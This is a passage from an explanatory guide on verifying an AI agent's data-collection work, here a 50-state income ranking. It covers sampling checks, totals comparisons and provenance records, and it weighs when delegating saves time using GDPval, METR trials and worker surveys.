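To recalculate the ranking, the analyst works out the growth rates from the 200 inputs without using the agent's formulas. Rerunning the agent's script doesn't count. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), which traces results back to workbook cells, reports that the tracing for one of its own calculations reused the existing code and so couldn't test whether that code was right.

An analyst can test a single formula more quickly by entering made-up numbers in a copy of the workbook. For example, one state could have an income of 80 and a population of 1 in 2019, and an income of 200 and a population of 2 in 2024. Income per person rises from 80 to 100, so the growth cell should show 25%. If the formula divides by the new value, the cell shows 20%. If it uses the 2024 population in both years, the cell shows 150%. If the cell doesn't change when the new numbers are entered, it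 probably contains a hard-coded number.

Recalculation can't show whether the inputs are right, since correct formulas will turn 200 outdated figures into 50 outdated growth rates.

### How many cells to check against the source

The most independent check is to look up the figures again in the official source. Few people will do this for all 200, so they check a sample, which can easily miss every error. If ten cells are wrong, the chance that 20 random cells are all correct is

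(190 / 200) × (189 / 199) × … × (171 / 181) ≈ 34%

The first fraction is the chance that the first cell is right, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on for all 20 cells. With other numbers of errors, the results are:

| Wrong cells among 200 | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 155 cells |
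| 10 | 34% | 51 cells |
| 42 | Under 1% | 13 cells |

A sample without errors is therefore weak evidence for a ranking that has to be perfect. Even a table with 26 wrong cells would pass a check of 20 cells about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the analyst recognises every wrong cell in the sample, but human reviewers often miss some.

Software can do some of the lookups. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that reopens the cited source for each claim and compares exact values mechanically. It rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. But reopening the agent's link only confirms that the number is on that page. To find out whether the agent used the right release, the analyst has to start from the statistics agency's website.

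### What to check first

Agents' errors tend to cluster, so a few targeted checks can be more likely to find them than a larger random sample. Suppose the agent took all the 2019 incomes from an old release, and the agency has since revised every figure. Checking four random cells would miss that column 31% of the time, but checking one cell from each of the four columns would always find the error.

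The analyst should check the formulas first, because one mistake there affects all 50 growth rates. If Excel doesn't flag any row's formula as different from its neighbours, the analyst has to test the formula only once.

Next, the analyst can test the whole column at once by adding up the 50 state incomes and the District of Columbia's and comparing the sum with the published national figure, which includes the District. If the agent pasted in the District's row by mistake, pushing Florida and the later states down a row and Wyoming off the end, the sum is off by the difference between the District's income and Wyoming's. That difference is tiny compared with the national total, so the analyst should compare the exact figures. The sum will usually also differ if the agent used an old release. This check does not catch a swap between two states, such as Kansas and Arkansas, because the total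 stays the same.

Comparing the first and last rows with the source takes a moment and reveals most shifts of this kind, because Wyoming would have Wisconsin's figure.

Extreme values are worth checking because large errors tend to push a state towards the top or bottom of the ranking, where readers also look first. Checking all four figures for the top five and bottom five states takes 40 lookups. This would find the single wrong input that moved a state from 40th place to 5th, but not a failed download for Ohio that the script had replaced with the national average, because Ohio would stay near the middle. Checking a random sample of the remaining states gives some chance of finding an error like that.

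### Records that make checking cheap

How long these checks take depends largely on what the agent recorded. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook to which researchers had attached their measurement files but typed the results in by hand, so nothing connected a stored number to its file. Duplicate, contradictory and wrongly scaled numbers stayed in the notebook. The paper proposes tying each number to the file or formula it came from.

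An analyst can ask for similar records when delegating the 50-state task:

| Record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| A source link, release and retrieval date for each figure | Sorting by release shows whether the agent mixed old and new data |
| The downloaded files, unedited | The analyst can recalculate from the original data, even if the website has changed |
| Inputs on a separate sheet from formulas | Typed numbers among the formulas stand out |
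| A list of figures the agent couldn't find | Figures found and not found should add up to 200 |

A single source entry is enough for a column whose figures all come from one official table, but more detail helps when they come from many pages. *DataRecycle* (2026) describes a table in which selecting a cell shows each source's address, the exact passage, and labels for the place, measure, year and unit. A reviewer can see from the labels that a figure is for 2023 without searching the page, but the labels are extracted automatically and can also be wrong.

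Tracing figures to their sources also exposes those that have none. *OntoKG-EQ* linked all but 27 of more than 6,000 values to cells in the original workbooks. Some of the 27 were default values that software had filled in where the input was missing. In the 50-state task, the agent might have invented a population figure that has no source.

An agent can make mistakes in its record of sources, for example by listing the newest release for a figure it took from an older one. Files that the harness saves automatically are better evidence than a source list the agent writes at the end, because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

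## When does delegating save time?

Delegating a data task saves time if instructing the agent, checking its work and repairing it take less time than doing the task by hand. Errors that nobody catches also have a cost, so the full rule is to delegate if

instructing time + checking time + (chance of a detected failure × repair time) + expected cost of undetected errors < cost of doing the work oneself

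Suppose the analyst could do the 50-state task by hand in 180 minutes. With an agent, the analyst spends 10 minutes on the request and 40 minutes on checks, which have a 40% chance of finding a problem that takes 60 minutes to repair. Before undetected errors, the average is

10 + 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 74 minutes

Delegating therefore saves 106 minutes, minus any time lost to undetected errors. The numbers are invented, but the 60-minute repair is a third of the time the task takes by hand, which is about the share METR's reviewers estimated for repairing agent-written code. The agent's runtime doesn't count if the analyst does something else in the meantime, but time spent watching the agent or answering its questions does.

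Delegating saves little or no time if the analyst has to find every figure again to check it. Suppose an analyst doing the job by hand spends 150 of the 180 minutes finding the 200 figures, at 45 seconds each. Looking them all up to check the agent's work would also take 150 minutes, raising the total for delegating to 184. Repairs might be quicker because the analyst would already have the right figures, but even with instant repairs, delegating would save only 20 minutes.

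Whether the analyst can repair a failed result or has to start over matters less. If the analyst had to redo the whole task by hand after each failure, the average would be 10 + 40 + 0.4 × 180 = 122 minutes. Delegating would still save time as long as the chance of failure was below 72%.

### Review and rework in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to professional work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as accountant, nurse and estate agent. Experts in each field based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the model's result with a human professional's without knowing which was which.

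On the 220 tasks the researchers analysed, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's result took 109. The researchers assumed that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the model's version isn't better than a human's. With *M* for the model's running time, *R* for review time, *H* for the time by hand and *w* for the share of tasks the model wins, the expected time is

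*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but with review and rework the professional finished only 1.12 times as fast:

| Model | Tasks won | Speed of the model alone | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts until one succeeds |
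|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A single attempt saves time only if the model's win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o falls below that, so the professional loses more time reviewing its work than its successes save. Review and rework also reduce the money saved. A GPT-5 run cost less than a dollar, compared with $361 for the professional's work, but the average rose to about $307 once review and rework were included.

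The last column is probably too optimistic for some tasks. It is calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success, but agents often misread a task the same way each time, and then further attempts only add more reviewing. However, the researchers point out that people would improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

Assuming that every loss means starting again understates the savings. Other experts who rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing results bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, which make up at most 18% of all tasks, the average time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185.

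But the estimate also leaves out two terms of the break-even rule. It doesn't count the time spent writing the request, even though GDPval's requests were unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length by omitting details such as where to find the data. The estimate also doesn't count the harm from errors the reviewer misses.

Newer models do much better. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a blog post that proposes a similar delegation rule, uses GPT-5.2's 72% rate of wins and ties and estimates a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. OpenAI reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5's running time and the same review time, that rate would cut the 404 minutes to about 174, making the work 2.3 times as fast. The table counts only wins, so its results aren't directly comparable with this one.

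Review would then take 109 of the 174 minutes. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, unless reviews got shorter. As models improve, making their results easier to check therefore saves more time than making the results slightly better.

### Are developers faster with AI?

Unlike GDPval, which calculated savings with a formula, METR timed people at work. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 software developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The most common tools were the code editor Cursor and two Claude models of the time.

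The developers forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Checking and correcting the AI's work explain part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects very well, which made them fast without help, and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. Delegating may also slow down an analyst who has built the 50-state table every year, while an analyst who has never seen the statistics agency's website has more to gain from it.

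The result comes from experienced developers working on large, demanding projects with tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again and now needed 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

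METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and developers that AI might help most.

Agents also made it harder to measure time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and couldn't say how long the first task had taken them. An analyst who answers e-mails while an agent collects the state figures has the same problem.

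### Why AI feels faster than it is

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time the tasks took. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

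AI saved people about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no time on the easy ones. It made a clear difference in speed on only three of the 24 tasks. People accurately predicted, on average, how long they would take without AI. They expected to be over a minute faster with it, but the tasks they did with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted.

GPT-4o needed about three seconds to respond, so people spent nearly all their time writing prompts and reading and using the answers. On a logic problem, its long, abstract answers were so hard to follow that people took almost two minutes longer with AI than without it.

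Ratings of effort fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale when people used AI, and the researchers suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. That would also help explain why the developers didn't notice that they had become slower. The study used an old model and tasks of under five minutes, so it doesn't show that people misjudge long data tasks by as much. Saving effort is still a benefit, even when it saves no time. Copying 200 figures is tedious, and an analyst may reasonably prefer 180 minutes of checking and other work to 180 minutes of copying.

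Self-reported time savings are likely to be much too high. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason for the difference is that AI leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst might add a ranking of 500 counties because an agent can do it in minutes. It would have taken days by hand, but the agent hasn't saved those days if nobody needed the ranking.

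METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The respondents weren't a representative sample, since only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed took part.

### Time spent correcting AI output

Reported savings look much smaller among ordinary workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter of workers who had used AI in the previous week thought it had saved them less than an hour, and 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours.

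Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* reports that 37% of the time saved with AI is then spent on corrections, so someone who saves five hours a week keeps about three. According to Quartz, the figure comes from a survey of 3,200 employees in North America, Europe and Asia, 85% of whom said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. In Semafor's *Time well spent* (2026), the reporter recognised the problem from having AI organise data in tables and then checking each cell.

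Such surveys are a weak basis for estimating the checking and repair terms of the break-even rule. Workday's figure amounts to about a week and a half per employee per year, or a little over an hour a week. In another survey, described by the Miami Herald, most employees reported spending more than six hours a week managing their chatbots, apparently including time to gather files and background information for them. Workday sells business software. Both surveys rely on people's estimates of their own time and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

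An analyst with a recurring task can better measure whether an agent saves time by copying METR's method on a small scale. Before each update, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to use the agent, then records the minutes they spend. A few updates won't give a precise answer, but they would reveal a large difference without relying on how fast the work felt. The agent's own time estimates can't replace these records because they are often wrong and don't include the analyst's time.

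### Which tasks to delegate

Delegating is more likely to meet the break-even rule when the results are quick to check. A script that sorts 50 states by growth rate is easy to check because anyone can see whether the rates are in order. A list of every clinic within 65 miles is hard to check because the only way to find a missing clinic is to search again. Many other tasks fall in between, and their results are quicker to check if the agent saves its sources and leaves its formulas visible.

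Tasks with many similar rows and a known total are especially suitable for delegation, because each extra row adds work by hand but hardly any checking. If the analyst wants the same four figures for 3,000 counties, collecting all 12,000 by hand at 45 seconds per figure would take 150 hours. Comparing the sums with the published state totals takes a few formulas and would reveal most missing counties, duplicates and outdated columns. It would not reveal figures swapped between two counties in the same state, so this approach works best when an occasional wrong row does little harm.

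Very small tasks are often not worth delegating. If an analyst needs one state's population, opening the official table takes a minute or two. Checking an agent's answer means opening the same table, so writing the request is extra work. One Useful Thing gives a larger example, a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check. Because writing the request also takes time, the analyst saves less than 30 minutes if the agent succeeds and loses more than 30 if it fails. The agent therefore has to succeed in well over half of its attempts for delegating to save time on average.

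Tasks also suit delegation when errors are easy to reverse. If a colleague spots a wrong figure in a draft, it takes a few minutes to fix. But if the agent has already sent the table to 300 clients or paid an invoice, correcting the figure doesn't undo the damage. For tasks like these, the analyst can often let the agent prepare the table or payment, then send it themselves.

Some tasks also depend on knowledge that takes a long time to write down. If the analyst knows from experience which footnotes matter, explaining this in the request may take longer than building the table.

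Whether a 50-state table is accurate enough depends on its use. For a map showing roughly where incomes grew fastest, two wrong figures out of 200 would probably change nothing. But if a charity uses the table to give grants to the five states where incomes grew slowest, one wrong figure could send money to the wrong state. The agent's work takes the same time in both cases, but an undetected error could do much more harm in the second.

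### How closely to supervise

The best argument for light supervision is that agents are improving quickly, while a person's time remains expensive. One expert review in GDPval cost $86, enough to pay for over 100 runs of GPT-5. Even careful reviewers miss many of the errors in a spreadsheet, which limits the value of close checking. People also make errors when they do the work by hand, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out both the review of human work and the chance that it is bad. Expecting flawless tables from agents but not from colleagues therefore makes delegation look worse than it is.

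The argument for close supervision is that rare, expensive errors don't show up in average savings. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 results that lost in GDPval as catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is at most 1.8% of all tasks. But GPT-5 saved an average of about $54 per task, so if reviewers missed half of these failures, an average loss of around $6,000 per missed failure would cancel the saving. Falling error rates don't fully solve this, because people check less carefully when nearly everything is fine.

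Which argument is stronger depends on what a missed error costs and how much a longer check reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious undetected error when the analyst does the 50-state task by hand, 10% with an agent and a 40-minute check, and 3% with an agent and a 100-minute check. The longer check also finds more to repair, so the chance of a repair rises from 40% to 47%. The expected cost in minutes is then:

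| Cost of a missed error | By hand | Agent, 40-minute check | Agent, 100-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 182 | 77 | 139 |
| 20 hours | 240 | 194 | 174 |
| 100 hours | 480 | 674 | 318 |

The short check is best for a rough draft. The longer one becomes worthwhile when a missed error loses more than about 15 hours. For the errors that lose the most time, delegating with the short check is worse than working by hand, even though the delegated task and check take less than half as long.

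These results depend heavily on how much the longer check reduces the risk. If the extra hour reduced it only from 10% to 8%, the check would save time on average only if a missed error caused more than about 50 hours of extra work. Rereading the finished table for an hour may well do no better than that. Targeted checks, such as comparing totals with published figures, are likely to achieve more in the same time.

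The analyst can't judge the risk from months without complaints, because undetected errors don't produce complaints. Checking one old table fully against the source would take 150 minutes, but it would show what the usual 40-minute check had missed.
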